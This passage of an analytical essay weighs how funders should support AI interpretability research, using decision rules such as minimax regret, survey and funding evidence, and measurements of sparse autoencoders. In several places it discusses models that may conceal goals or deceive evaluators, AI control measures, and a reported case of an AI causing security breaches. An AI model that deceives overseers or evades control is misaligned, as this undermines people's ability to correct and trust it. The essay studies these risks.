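regret = best payoff available on that view − payoff of the chosen project

The funder finds each project's largest regret and picks the project whose largest regret is smallest. Lecture slides from cemmap, a London research centre for econometrics, credit the rule to the statistician L. J. Savage.

| Regret | Normal-technology view | Transformative view | Hard-alignment view | Maximum |
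|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Reliability and resilience work | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Work to slow AI development | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Interpretability wins, although it is the best project on only one view. A literal "no-regrets" action would have to be the best option on every view, giving it a row of zeros. Most people who use the phrase seem to mean something closer to an action with positive value.

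Max-min, a more cautious rule, ranks projects only by their worst payoff. It would rate resilience work no higher than doing nothing, because both have a worst payoff of 0. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, calls max-min decisions "often too conservative". Minimax regret avoids this problem because it counts what the funder could have gained.

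### How much a win on regret is worth

Interpretability has the smallest maximum regret, but that regret is still large. On the hard-alignment view, the funder gets 1 unit of good when 8 were available, a regret of 7. RAND counts a strategy as robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and values, and 7 out of 8 is not small. Savage recommended minimizing maximum regret when everyone is sure that some option's largest loss will still seem acceptable, but a supporter of a halt would hardly accept a loss of 7 units.

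The result also depends on which projects are in the table. Without the option to slow AI, the best payoff on the hard-alignment view is 1, from interpretability, and interpretability and resilience work tie with a maximum regret of 5. Interpretability has the lowest maximum regret in the original table only because the table includes slowing AI, a project the funder does not choose.

The rule takes no account of how likely a view is. The choice between interpretability and resilience work depends on the 7 and the 8 in the hard-alignment column, whether that view has a one-in-three or a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. RAND lists this sensitivity to unlikely disasters among the rule's faults, and adds that the rule can be undemocratic in a group, since it gives each view equal weight however many people hold it. Leaving out views can also understate a project's maximum regret. Adding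 the present-harms view, for example, could raise that maximum but never lower it.

Researchers in other fields use the rule despite these faults. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies across 100 model structures from published work. The study averages over uncertain numbers within each structure, where probabilities are easier to defend, and applies minimax regret only across the structures. A funder could do the same with AI, for example by averaging over arrival dates within the transformative view and comparing regret between views. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* cites a precedent in research funding, a 2017 analysis of how much to invest in agricultural research when future social and economic conditions are unknown.

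Such analysis is still mostly a proposal in AI governance. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests building a model that generates tens of thousands of scenarios and testing policies against all of them. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

### Splitting the budget

A funder can also split the money. Suppose each of the three projects gets a third of it and yields a third of its full payoff. The combined payoffs are then 3, 4.3 and 3 across the three views, and the regrets are 5, 3.7 and 5. The maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for interpretability alone.

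The best split by this test is about 14 percent for interpretability, 46 for resilience work and 40 for slowing AI, which lowers the maximum regret to 4.7. Interpretability gets the smallest share even though it is the best single project, because the other two do more for the funder on the views where interpretability is weak. Dropping interpretability would raise the maximum regret only slightly, to 5.3 with the best split of the other two. When the goal is a robust portfolio, a project's own robustness is a poor guide to how much money it should get.

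At equal weights, however, the even split has a lower expected value than interpretability alone (3.4 compared with 4.0). When payoffs rise in proportion to spending, no mixture can have a higher expected value than the best single project.

However, payoffs usually rise more slowly than spending. Holden Karnofsky gives this as his main reason for dividing funds in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written when he was running Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or risks from advanced AI, once the best opportunities have funding, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose ten worldviews each favor a different cause, and a standard grant does 5 units of good in the best cause and 1 unit in each of the others. One grant to each cause then does 14 units of good in total. At the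 rate Karnofsky guessed, putting all ten grants into the best cause does only 10.

Karnofsky also has an argument that doesn't require comparing the worldviews' payoffs. If people with different values bargained before any of them knew who would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with the money should support everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would do perhaps half as much good by their own values, but the others would gain a great deal.

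He limits the advice to large funders who find several worldviews plausible and think them roughly equal in expected value. It does not suit somebody giving $100,000 a year, or a funder who thinks one cause is orders of magnitude better than the rest. The second exception matters a lot here, because the invented table makes the best project worth 8 on every view, and someone who fears extinction might multiply a whole column by a thousand. If that column is the transformative view, interpretability is easily the best choice on both expected value and regret. If it is the hard-alignment view, slowing AI is. RAND also describes relative regret, which divides each regret by the best payoff on that view. Multiplying a column doesn't change relative regret, because the measure treats the stakes on every view as equal, but people who fear extinction dispute that the stakes are equal.

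### If interpretability could do harm

If interpretability did harm on the hard-alignment view, perhaps because its discoveries helped companies build stronger models, its payoff there might be −2 instead of 1. It would then no longer have positive value on every view. Its regret on the hard-alignment view would rise to 10, and its expected value at equal weights would fall to 3.0. Resilience work, with a maximum regret of 8 and an expected value of 3.7, would now beat it on both tests.

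With these numbers, both rankings change as soon as the payoff drops below zero, so whether there is any net harm matters more than its size. A funder who relies on interpretability being safe on every view needs a reason to think that its smallest payoff is positive.

### The next dollar

The table shows the payoff of a whole budget, but a funder deciding on one more grant needs to know what that grant would add. Suppose a field has spent $100 million and produced benefits worth $300 million, an average of $3 per dollar. If Karnofsky's guess describes its returns, so that ten times the money always does twice the good, the next dollar does only about 30 percent as much good as the average one. It would produce about 90 cents of benefit, which makes it a bad investment even though the field's spending so far has been an excellent one.

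His figure is a rough intuition about whole causes, and he gives no estimate for interpretability. Returns could even rise for a while if an audit is useless until it covers most of a model, because later funding would then add more value than early funding. If partial progress is useful, as Amodei argues, steady or falling returns are more likely.

Even a dollar that returns more than a dollar has an opportunity cost, which is the good it would have done in its best other use. If the next dollar returns $1.20 in interpretability and $2 in resilience work, spending it on interpretability gives up 80 cents. The best other use may lie outside AI. If we add the unrelated project that does 2 units of good on every view to the table, its maximum regret is 6. That is lower than interpretability's, which had been the lowest, even though the unrelated project is not the best on any view.

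As a rule of thumb, Karnofsky's organisation funded each cause until returns fell sharply or the money could clearly do more elsewhere. It also tried to compare grants with giving cash to poor people. Moving money from a project with lower marginal returns to one with higher marginal returns improves the whole portfolio, even if both projects are good.

### When the results arrive

Interpretability's payoff of 8 on the transformative view assumes that the audit tools are ready before the systems they would inspect, as Amodei hopes. If the tools instead have an even chance of being ready in time, and are worth nothing on this view if they are late, the payoff falls to 4. Interpretability's expected value with the views weighted equally then falls to 2.7, a full point below resilience work.

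If the chance is only one in four, the payoff falls to 2. Interpretability is then not the best project under any view, and its expected value of 2.0 is the lowest of the three. Yet its maximum regret is still 7, the smallest in the table, because its largest regret is in a column that lateness does not affect. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon therefore has reason to be wary of arguments for interpretability based on minimax regret.

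Interpretability research might still finish in time if AI does much of it. Suppose a reliable audit needs eight more years of work at today's pace, and dangerous systems are four years away. After two years, AI begins to triple the speed of both interpretability research and AI development. The remaining six years of work on the audit take two, so it is ready in year four. But the remaining two years of AI development take eight months, so the dangerous systems still arrive first, by 16 months instead of four years. For the audit to come first, AI would have to speed up interpretability more than three times as much as it speeds up AI development.

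Slowing AI would also give the audit more time, so these two projects may be worth more together than the table shows. Timing matters less on the normal-technology view, because most users of any useful tools would still be in the future.

### Learning which view is right

Research can also be valuable because it helps the funder decide where to put the rest of the money. If the views have equal weight and there is no further evidence, interpretability is the best choice in the original table, with an expected value of 4. If the funder could first learn for certain which view was true, it could choose the best project for that view, and the expected value would be 8. The difference, 4, is the value of perfect information.

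No study would be that reliable. A less reliable one might point to the true view 60 percent of the time and to each of the other two 20 percent of the time. If it points to the normal-technology view, the funder should give that view a weight of 60 percent, and resilience work becomes the best choice, with an expected value of 5.4. If it points to the transformative view, interpretability is best at 5.6, and if it points to the hard-alignment view, slowing AI is best at 4.8. The three results are equally likely, so the average is about 5.3 and the study is worth about 1.3. The funder could spend nearly a quarter of the budget on it and still expect a better outcome than without it. A study that was right 40 percent of the time would be worth less than 0.1, because it would seldom change the decision and would gain little when it did.

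Interpretability research could help decide between views of AI risk if it showed whether models conceal goals. It would provide much less evidence about how quickly hospitals and factories will adopt AI, which is central to the normal-technology view. A scan that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the model may be harmless or the tool may be weak. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right, but the methods they suggest include monitoring how people use AI, collecting reports of failures, and joint research by people with opposed worldviews. Interpretability research should get credit only for evidence that these other methods would not provide.

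Information also has no value to a funder who would make the same grants regardless of the findings. RAND favours adaptive strategies, in which decision makers act now and plan to change course as evidence comes in, but it warns that people can feign adaptivity to put off hard choices. It is easy to agree on more research when the alternative is a decision about slowing AI. One safeguard is for funders to decide in advance which findings would lead them to move money, and where they would move it. However, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* points out that where everyone has reasons for secrecy, the signal to change course may come only when it is already time to act.

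## What has been agreed in public, and what has been funded

A joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025 is the clearest evidence that interpretability appeals to people with different views of AI risk. It came out of a workshop that July at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, all attended. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on conversations with the others there and elsewhere. Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor reworked it a few times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

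This makes the essay better evidence than a petition, because each of the five could strike out anything he did not believe. But the process also favours agreement, because the writers were looking for common ground and could settle a dispute over a sentence by making it vaguer.

Interpretability comes up in the sixth of eleven points, which is about alignment. All five agree that nobody has solved alignment even for current systems, and that it is important to invest in research on it. They give four examples of such research:

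- monitoring a model's chain of thought
- mechanistic interpretability
- scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check
- the science of generalisation, which studies how a model's training carries over to new situations

The sentence gives no amounts or ranking, and it does not specify whether interpretability means single probes or full reverse-engineering. Someone who would spend $5 million of a $100 million safety budget on interpretability could sign it, as could someone who would spend $60 million.

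The five introduce their policy proposals by saying they see many actions as "sensible in any possible future world". This is close to a claim of robustness, but it covers a list of proposals that includes whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. The essay is more specific about access, where the five want independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems both during training and at the end of it, and legal safe harbours for outside safety researchers. If outside interpretability researchers lack access rather than money, these proposals could help them more than a general call for investment.

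### The disagreement inside the agreement

All five expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations miss. They conclude that nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. The main dispute between the two camps is whether other ways of controlling AI will also help manage its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, though they also consider alignment helpful. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think so only for weaker systems.

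How much to spend on interpretability depends partly on whether spending limits, logs and restricted permissions can contain a misaligned system. If they can, funders may prefer them to interpretability because they are cheap and engineers already understand them. If those controls will eventually fail, they can't replace alignment research, and it makes sense to keep funding interpretability long after its returns have started to fall.

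Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the dispute in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But the dispute is about how far control can go, which gives neither side a reason to stop supporting interpretability research.

The essay also has signatories from only two of the four views. Yudkowsky and Soares did not sign it, and nobody signed it on behalf of the present-harms view.

### The American plan and what followed

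The Trump administration has also endorsed interpretability, although it wants AI to advance faster. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once" (reproduced in CNAS 2025). The plan includes an item headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", which is based on the fact that people poorly understand the inner workings of frontier systems (quoted in Insurance Journal 2025). The administration proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which had already run a programme on explainable AI.

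The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed this as a call for "major investment", though the plan specifies no amount. ARI argues on national security grounds that a model must behave predictably if it guides a weapon or helps an intelligence analyst. This motive differs from Amodei's fear of a deceptive model. If the research succeeds, armed forces could use AI more widely, which some people who want interpretability for safety's sake would not count as a benefit.

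Others thought the plan did too little. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded within a week. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists interpretability among the gaps that may need more active federal involvement. Insurance Journal's contributor complained that the plan ignores how much harder the problem could become with superintelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* goes beyond research grants, calling for agreements between interpretability experts and government laboratories and for agencies to favour interpretable AI when they buy systems. A purchasing rule could be a stronger commitment than a statement of support, because an agency that followed it would sometimes have to turn down a more capable product.

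The government took eleven months to publish details of the research programme. They appeared in June 2026 in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams that want to take part. DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that develops tests for AI. The three research areas are interpretability, AI control (making systems reliably carry out what people intend) and robustness against deliberate attack. The organisers brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to settle on the research problems. University researchers are to get access to frontier models and large-scale computing power, which they usually lack. The guide does not give a budget.

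Even with a budget, it would be hard to tell how much was going to white-box research. DARPA defines interpretability as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people, and its five problems are correspondingly broad:

- **Causes inside the model.** Researchers are to find out which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and how those mechanisms behave under stress, so that an operator can predict what the system will do.
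- **Failures after long use.** Some systems go wrong only after many interactions. DARPA wants to trace such failures "without access to model internals", which makes this black-box research.
- **Explanations at scale.** Automated tools should explain models to different kinds of users, with constant checks that a fluent explanation is also true.
- **Agents.** An operator should be able to reconstruct why an AI agent set a goal, chose a plan, used a tool or changed what it keeps in memory.
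- **AI scientists.** When an AI system outperforms human experts, people need some way to check its discoveries. This is mostly a problem of evaluation.

DARPA also argues that public money is needed because private industry neglects these problems, since solving them for national security has no immediate commercial payoff. If so, public money funds research that would not otherwise happen. The argument is strongest for needs specific to the armed forces, such as keeping classified information separate, and weaker for tools that explain why an AI agent made a mistake, since many companies would pay for those.

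The White House has been less consistent. Its research priorities for fiscal year 2027 emphasized the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems (White House, 2025). The next year's memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), does not mention interpretability. It concentrates on using AI to speed up other sciences, partly to avoid branches of AI research where private capital is already abundant. The omission need not mean that the White House opposes interpretability research. Agencies can still propose it under computer science, and the memo came out only a month after DARPA's guide. But an agency that had planned interpretability work around the 2025 wording would, within a year, have lost its best argument for funding it.

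Neither memo provides money, because Congress decides what agencies may spend. The American engineering society ASME reports in *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* that the administration proposed large cuts to major science agencies for 2026, Congress largely preserved their core funding, and the administration then asked for cuts again. A government can therefore make interpretability a priority while trying to shrink the agencies that would pay for it.

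### Lists from Britain and Singapore

In February 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, published its first AI strategy. Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world* lists explainable AI as one of five areas the strategy covers. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, its biggest investment area for the period. The announcement gives separate figures for some parts of the plan, such as up to £137 million for AI-enabled scientific discovery and £36 million for a supercomputer in Cambridge, but none for explainable AI. "Explainable AI" usually refers to methods that explain outputs to users, so the strategy is better evidence of support for those methods than for circuits or sparse autoencoders.

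The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) has a wider range of contributors. It came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, where more than 100 people from companies, universities and governments in 11 countries, including the United States and China, discussed which safety research they could all support. They sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring systems and intervening in them after release. Interpretability is one of many topics it includes. The agreement is impressive because the participants' governments and employers compete with each other. But including a topic took nothing away from the others, so a contributor who thought it mediocre had little reason to object.

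Endorsements like these are also less independent than they look. AEI opened its case for interpretability with a passage from a blog post by Anthropic, which does interpretability research and hopes to profit from it. DARPA drew its research problems partly from AI companies and from conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. Agreement among ten organisations is much weaker evidence if they endorsed interpretability after reading the same few essays than if each reached the conclusion alone. The joint essay in Asterisk is stronger evidence in this respect, because the two camps had argued against each other in public and had little reason to defer to each other.

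### Surveys that make people choose

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in 2024, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six votes to four for black-box evaluations. But it also drew two negative votes, and its supporters differed in how much they expected of it. Nanda put it in the "big if true" category. Hubinger thought it was the only way to rule out deception completely, and found it hard to imagine success without it "unless we just get lucky".

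The sample is small and leaves out most of the disagreement that matters here. The interviewer chose people partly for seniority and partly for how easy they were to reach, and all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviewer approached staff at MIRI, but none was available. The result is therefore evidence about opinion within the AI safety field, mostly among people who thought technical work could help. It is also old, and since then Nanda has lowered his hopes and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed the direction of their interpretability research.

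The interviews do suggest why support is so wide. Four of the 17 believed that anything that improves society's understanding of the problem is robustly helpful. Richard Ngo, one of the interviewees, called it "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps", often in ways nobody can predict. People with almost any view of AI can accept this argument. But it is a good argument for research in general, and applies equally to studying how hospitals use AI, how attackers use it, or how well people supervise it. It therefore gives a funder no reason to choose interpretability over other research.

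The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a more systematic survey in 2025. It asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by how important an advance would be and how tractable the problem was. Areas near the top included tests of whether models can help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, tests for deception and scheming, and monitoring of AI agents. None of these is itself interpretability research, though interpretability may help with the last two.

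Asking about tractability as well as importance can reverse a ranking. Suppose a specialist rates full reverse-engineering 5 out of 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and rates better tests for deception 4 for each. A funder who multiplies the two ratings gets 10 for reverse-engineering and 16 for the tests. In the joint essay, the five writers call the research "important" and say nothing about tractability, so they could all agree with such a specialist and still disagree about whether to fund the research.

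Even a perfect survey of this kind would not show how much money each area already has. The specialists also drew on knowledge of their own fields, and people tend to work on what they believe is important, so interpretability researchers might rank interpretability high and people who build behavioural tests might rank it low.

### Money from investors

Funding is stronger evidence of commitment than a signature, because the funder gives something up. Much of the money visibly tied to interpretability has come from investors in one company, the San Francisco start-up Goodfire. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The investment firm B Capital led the round, and Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, took part. If the valuation includes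 the new money, the investors bought about 12 percent of the company. The other $1.1 billion is an estimate of what the rest of the company is worth, not money spent on research.

Goodfire had already raised $50 million in 2025 (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Five firms invested in both rounds, so the second partly reflects the confidence of existing shareholders. Anthropic invested in the first. The two rounds total $200 million, well above Alexander's figure of "tens of millions of dollars" for the mechanistic branch, so he was presumably not counting all of this capital. The total is still small compared with federal research and development, which Kratsios and Vought put at about $200 billion a year. That is a thousand times as much, but it covers every field, and a start-up may spread its capital over several years.

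Goodfire's pitch to investors is mostly about better products. Its platform has two main uses, which are designing and monitoring models and extracting scientific knowledge from them. For the first, Goodfire cites a language model that produced half as many false statements after training guided by interpretability. For the second, it says it found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained on biological data. Randy Glein, Kevin Tu and Maxim Sirenko of DFJ Growth, which invested in the 2026 round, give similar reasons for investing. They point to the Alzheimer's work and to efficient tuning of models for financial firms. They also like the idea that a company could monitor, adjust or remove a mechanism once it was visible.

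Goodfire describes alignment as part of its mission, and a tool that halves the number of false statements a model makes would be valuable on the normal-technology view. But investors would have reason to fund that tool even if it could never detect a deceptive model, so their investment is some evidence that interpretability can improve products and much weaker evidence that it can prevent a catastrophe.

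The investment in Goodfire isn't strong evidence that its investors expect commercial success, because it can make sense even if they think the company will probably fail. Suppose they think Goodfire has a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $15 billion and a 90 percent chance of becoming worthless. Its expected value is then $1.5 billion, more than the valuation at which they invested. Venture capital firms make many such bets and rely on a few large successes.

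### A developer that wanted the tools for itself

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire was closer to a demand for safety. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a senior OpenAI executive suggested either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or working with it in another way. No sale followed, because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers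 as customers.

If the account is right, a leading developer was willing to consider a very high price for help in understanding its own models after something had gone wrong. But the account relies on unnamed sources and describes one executive's suggestion, not an offer. A buyer would also have been paying for scarce researchers and perhaps for an advantage over rivals. Most of the $5 billion would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders, so the purchase would have increased the amount of research only if the new owner then spent more on it than the old owners would have.

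According to the same report, Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire, its first direct investment in another start-up. If that was its share of the $50 million round, it supplied 2 percent of the money. Its participation is therefore better evidence of approval than of a large financial commitment. Anthropic's main investment in interpretability is its own research team.

OpenAI and Goodfire did agree on access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 arrangement under which Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Depending on the project, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, although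 the company also intends to publish findings. Such access may be more valuable to interpretability research than a large grant.

OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under a White House accord that AI companies had signed that September. In the same month, Altman had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreement falls short of Altman's pledge, and he suspects that OpenAI is retreating from it. Only one of the four assessors, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability. OpenAI treated reading a model's internals as one of several kinds of check, much as the joint essay does.

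### Philanthropy, and what the market leaves out

Philanthropic funders state their purpose more clearly. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky used to run, invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. It listed 21 research areas in five groups, one of which was about making models more transparent. The $40 million, which had to cover all of these areas, is a fifth of what Goodfire has raised in its two large rounds. Unlike a venture fund, Open Philanthropy did not need to earn the money back, so its call is better evidence that a funder expected the research to reduce risk. However, Open Philanthropy had already supported work on AI risk for about a decade, so the call does not show that new funders have come to share that expectation.

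Teams inside AI companies probably account for a large part of total spending on interpretability, but the companies do not publish separate budgets for them. Without those figures, it is impossible to calculate interpretability's share of all AI spending, or to know how much new charitable funding would replace money that companies were about to spend.

A charity can reduce that risk by paying for work that companies have little reason to do. Hospitals and banks will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers would pay a researcher to show that a popular tool gives false reassurance about deceptive models, or to publish an audit that embarrasses a developer. A start-up that sells interpretability tools has a reason not to look hard for their failures, and a developer that uses them to justify a release may not want to find any either. On the transformative view, these tests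 and audits are some of the most valuable research in the field. Investors are unlikely to fund them, so the case for additional philanthropic funding may be strong even while investors put large sums into other interpretability work.

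## Measurements of how far large networks can be understood

Interpretability is worth less under all four views of AI risk if people cannot understand large networks at an acceptable cost. "Understand" can mean at least three things. Naming parts means attaching a description to a component, such as "responds to mentions of Colorado". Explaining one answer means tracing the path from a prompt to the model's reply. Predicting behaviour means working out what a model will do in untested conditions. A loan applicant needs an explanation of one answer, while Amodei's brain scan would have to predict behaviour. Most published measurements are about naming parts.

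### Three features in two dimensions

To see how superposition could work, suppose a network has only two neurons and has to represent three features: dogs, music and tax. It could give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

dogs = (1, 0)
music = (−0.5, 0.87)
tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read a feature with the same multiplying and adding as a linear probe, but it treats a negative total as zero. A text about dogs produces the activations (1, 0). The readings are 1 for dogs and −0.5 for both music and tax. The negative readings count as zero, so the network correctly detects only dogs. A text about dogs and music produces the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5 for dogs, 0.5 for music and −1 for tax, so the network detects the right features, but at half their true strength. If a text is about all three, their directions cancel out and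 the network detects none of them.

Overlap is therefore worthwhile only when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in 1 percent of texts, then about 297 texts in 10,000 contain at least one feature and only three contain more than one. The network can represent a third feature but makes errors on about 1 percent of the texts that contain any feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that in very small networks used to study this trade-off, the most common and important features get their own dimensions, while rarer ones overlap.

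A researcher who examined only the first neuron in the example would find that dogs raise its activation, while music and tax both lower it. Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. They seriously hindered the first mechanistic interpretability project, which tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that researchers suspected superposition was the cause and turned to methods that look for directions instead of single neurons. The best known is the sparse autoencoder.

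### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

In the original design of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), training adjusts the dictionary of directions to lower this loss:

loss = (distance from activation to reconstruction)² + λ × (strength₁ + strength₂ + …)

The reconstruction is the sum of the dictionary's directions, each multiplied by its strength. The first term penalises whatever the reconstruction misses. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, since none can be negative. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value produces simpler descriptions that match the activations less closely. Every direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the second term by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

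Suppose the dictionary already contains the three correct directions, and λ is 0.1. For the text about dogs and music, giving the dog and music directions a strength of 1 each reconstructs the input perfectly, with a loss of 0.2. A strength of 0.9 each gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a loss of 0.19. Because the second loss is lower, training pushes the strengths below 1, which makes the reconstruction slightly wrong.

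The penalty can also distort the dictionary. If dogs and music often appear together, a single entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could represent the pair with a strength of 1 and a loss of 0.1. Training would favour this "dogs and music" entry even though the network represents the two separately. Some newer designs limit the number of active entries instead of penalising their strength. This stops the strengths from shrinking, but still favours a merged entry because it takes up one place instead of two.

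### What the dictionaries miss

The largest dictionary that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had about 34 million entries, which is the source of Amodei's "more than 30 million features". But about 65 percent of those entries never switched on in a sample of 10 million text fragments. The full dictionary would cover about 3 percent of the billion concepts that Amodei thinks a small model may contain, but the 12 million or so entries that did switch on would cover only about 1 percent. Anthropic's dictionaries used fewer than 300 entries at a time on average and left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

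In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much GPT-4 relies on what a dictionary of 16 million entries misses. They replaced some of the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, and the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Anyone who inspected GPT-4 through that dictionary would therefore be inspecting a noticeably weaker model. That might be good enough to find a common bias, but a rare dangerous behaviour could depend on what the dictionary leaves out.

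Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only about 30 percent of the features matched. Two different dictionaries can both be useful, but an auditor who finds no feature for deception in one can't rule out that another would contain one.

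A larger dictionary often splits a feature into narrower ones. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it became three features, one of which responded to strings that encode readable text. Splitting can reveal useful detail, but it means there is no obvious point at which the list of features is complete.

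Absorption is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a detector. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found an entry that seemed to mean "this word begins with S" but did not respond to the word "short". A separate entry for "short" had taken over the first-letter information. This follows from the training objective, which favors one active entry over two. A feature named "deception" could have similar exceptions that its name would not reveal.

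Researchers can also be too confident in the names they give features. Alexander describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection. Some common summary scores are poor evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned, because an SAE trained on a network with random weights can also score well on them.

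Even an accurate list of features would leave out how they relate to each other. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with Goodfire's Lee Sharkey, gives the days of the week as an example. In some networks, the directions for the days lie in a single plane, so a rotation turns each day into the next. A correct list of the seven days would leave out how the network calculates that Tuesday follows Monday.

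### Explaining one answer

Researchers have had some success in tracing how a model arrives at a single reply. In March 2025 Anthropic asked Claude to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the model represented "rabbit" before starting its line and then wrote towards it, whereas the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit". This change is good evidence that the model was using the plan, and not only representing a word that happened to come up later.

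Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and even those explanations captured only part of the computation. A person needed a few hours to explain the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 10,000 prompts would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. AI assistants could greatly reduce this time, but somebody would still have to check their explanations, and an explanation of one reply may not hold for the next.

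Researchers at Google DeepMind ran into that last problem in a 2023 study of how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, chose a letter in multiple-choice questions. They identified the components responsible and worked out what several of them seemed to do. But when they replaced the labels A to D with random letters, their account only partly explained the model's behaviour.

### Whether a short explanation exists

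In their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the Chinchilla study as one in a series of disappointments. Their main argument is that a neural network is a complex system, whose behaviour comes from an enormous number of interacting parts. An explanation is useful only if it is short enough for a person to grasp, and a large model's weights can fill a terabyte. They doubt that anyone can compress so much into something a person can hold in mind without losing what makes the model work.

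Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but from the top down, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule. Researchers would start with a broad property, such as honesty, and look for the pattern across the whole network that goes with it. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, known as representation engineering, so he is recommending a rival to the programme he criticises.

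The usual reply, which Potts also gives, is that a cell has no compact explanation either, yet biologists have worked out what many genes do and used that knowledge to treat disease. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a language model's computations as nearly biochemical in complexity, but notes that researchers have perfect information about them, which biologists lack. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* points to the circuits and orderly structures that researchers have already found.

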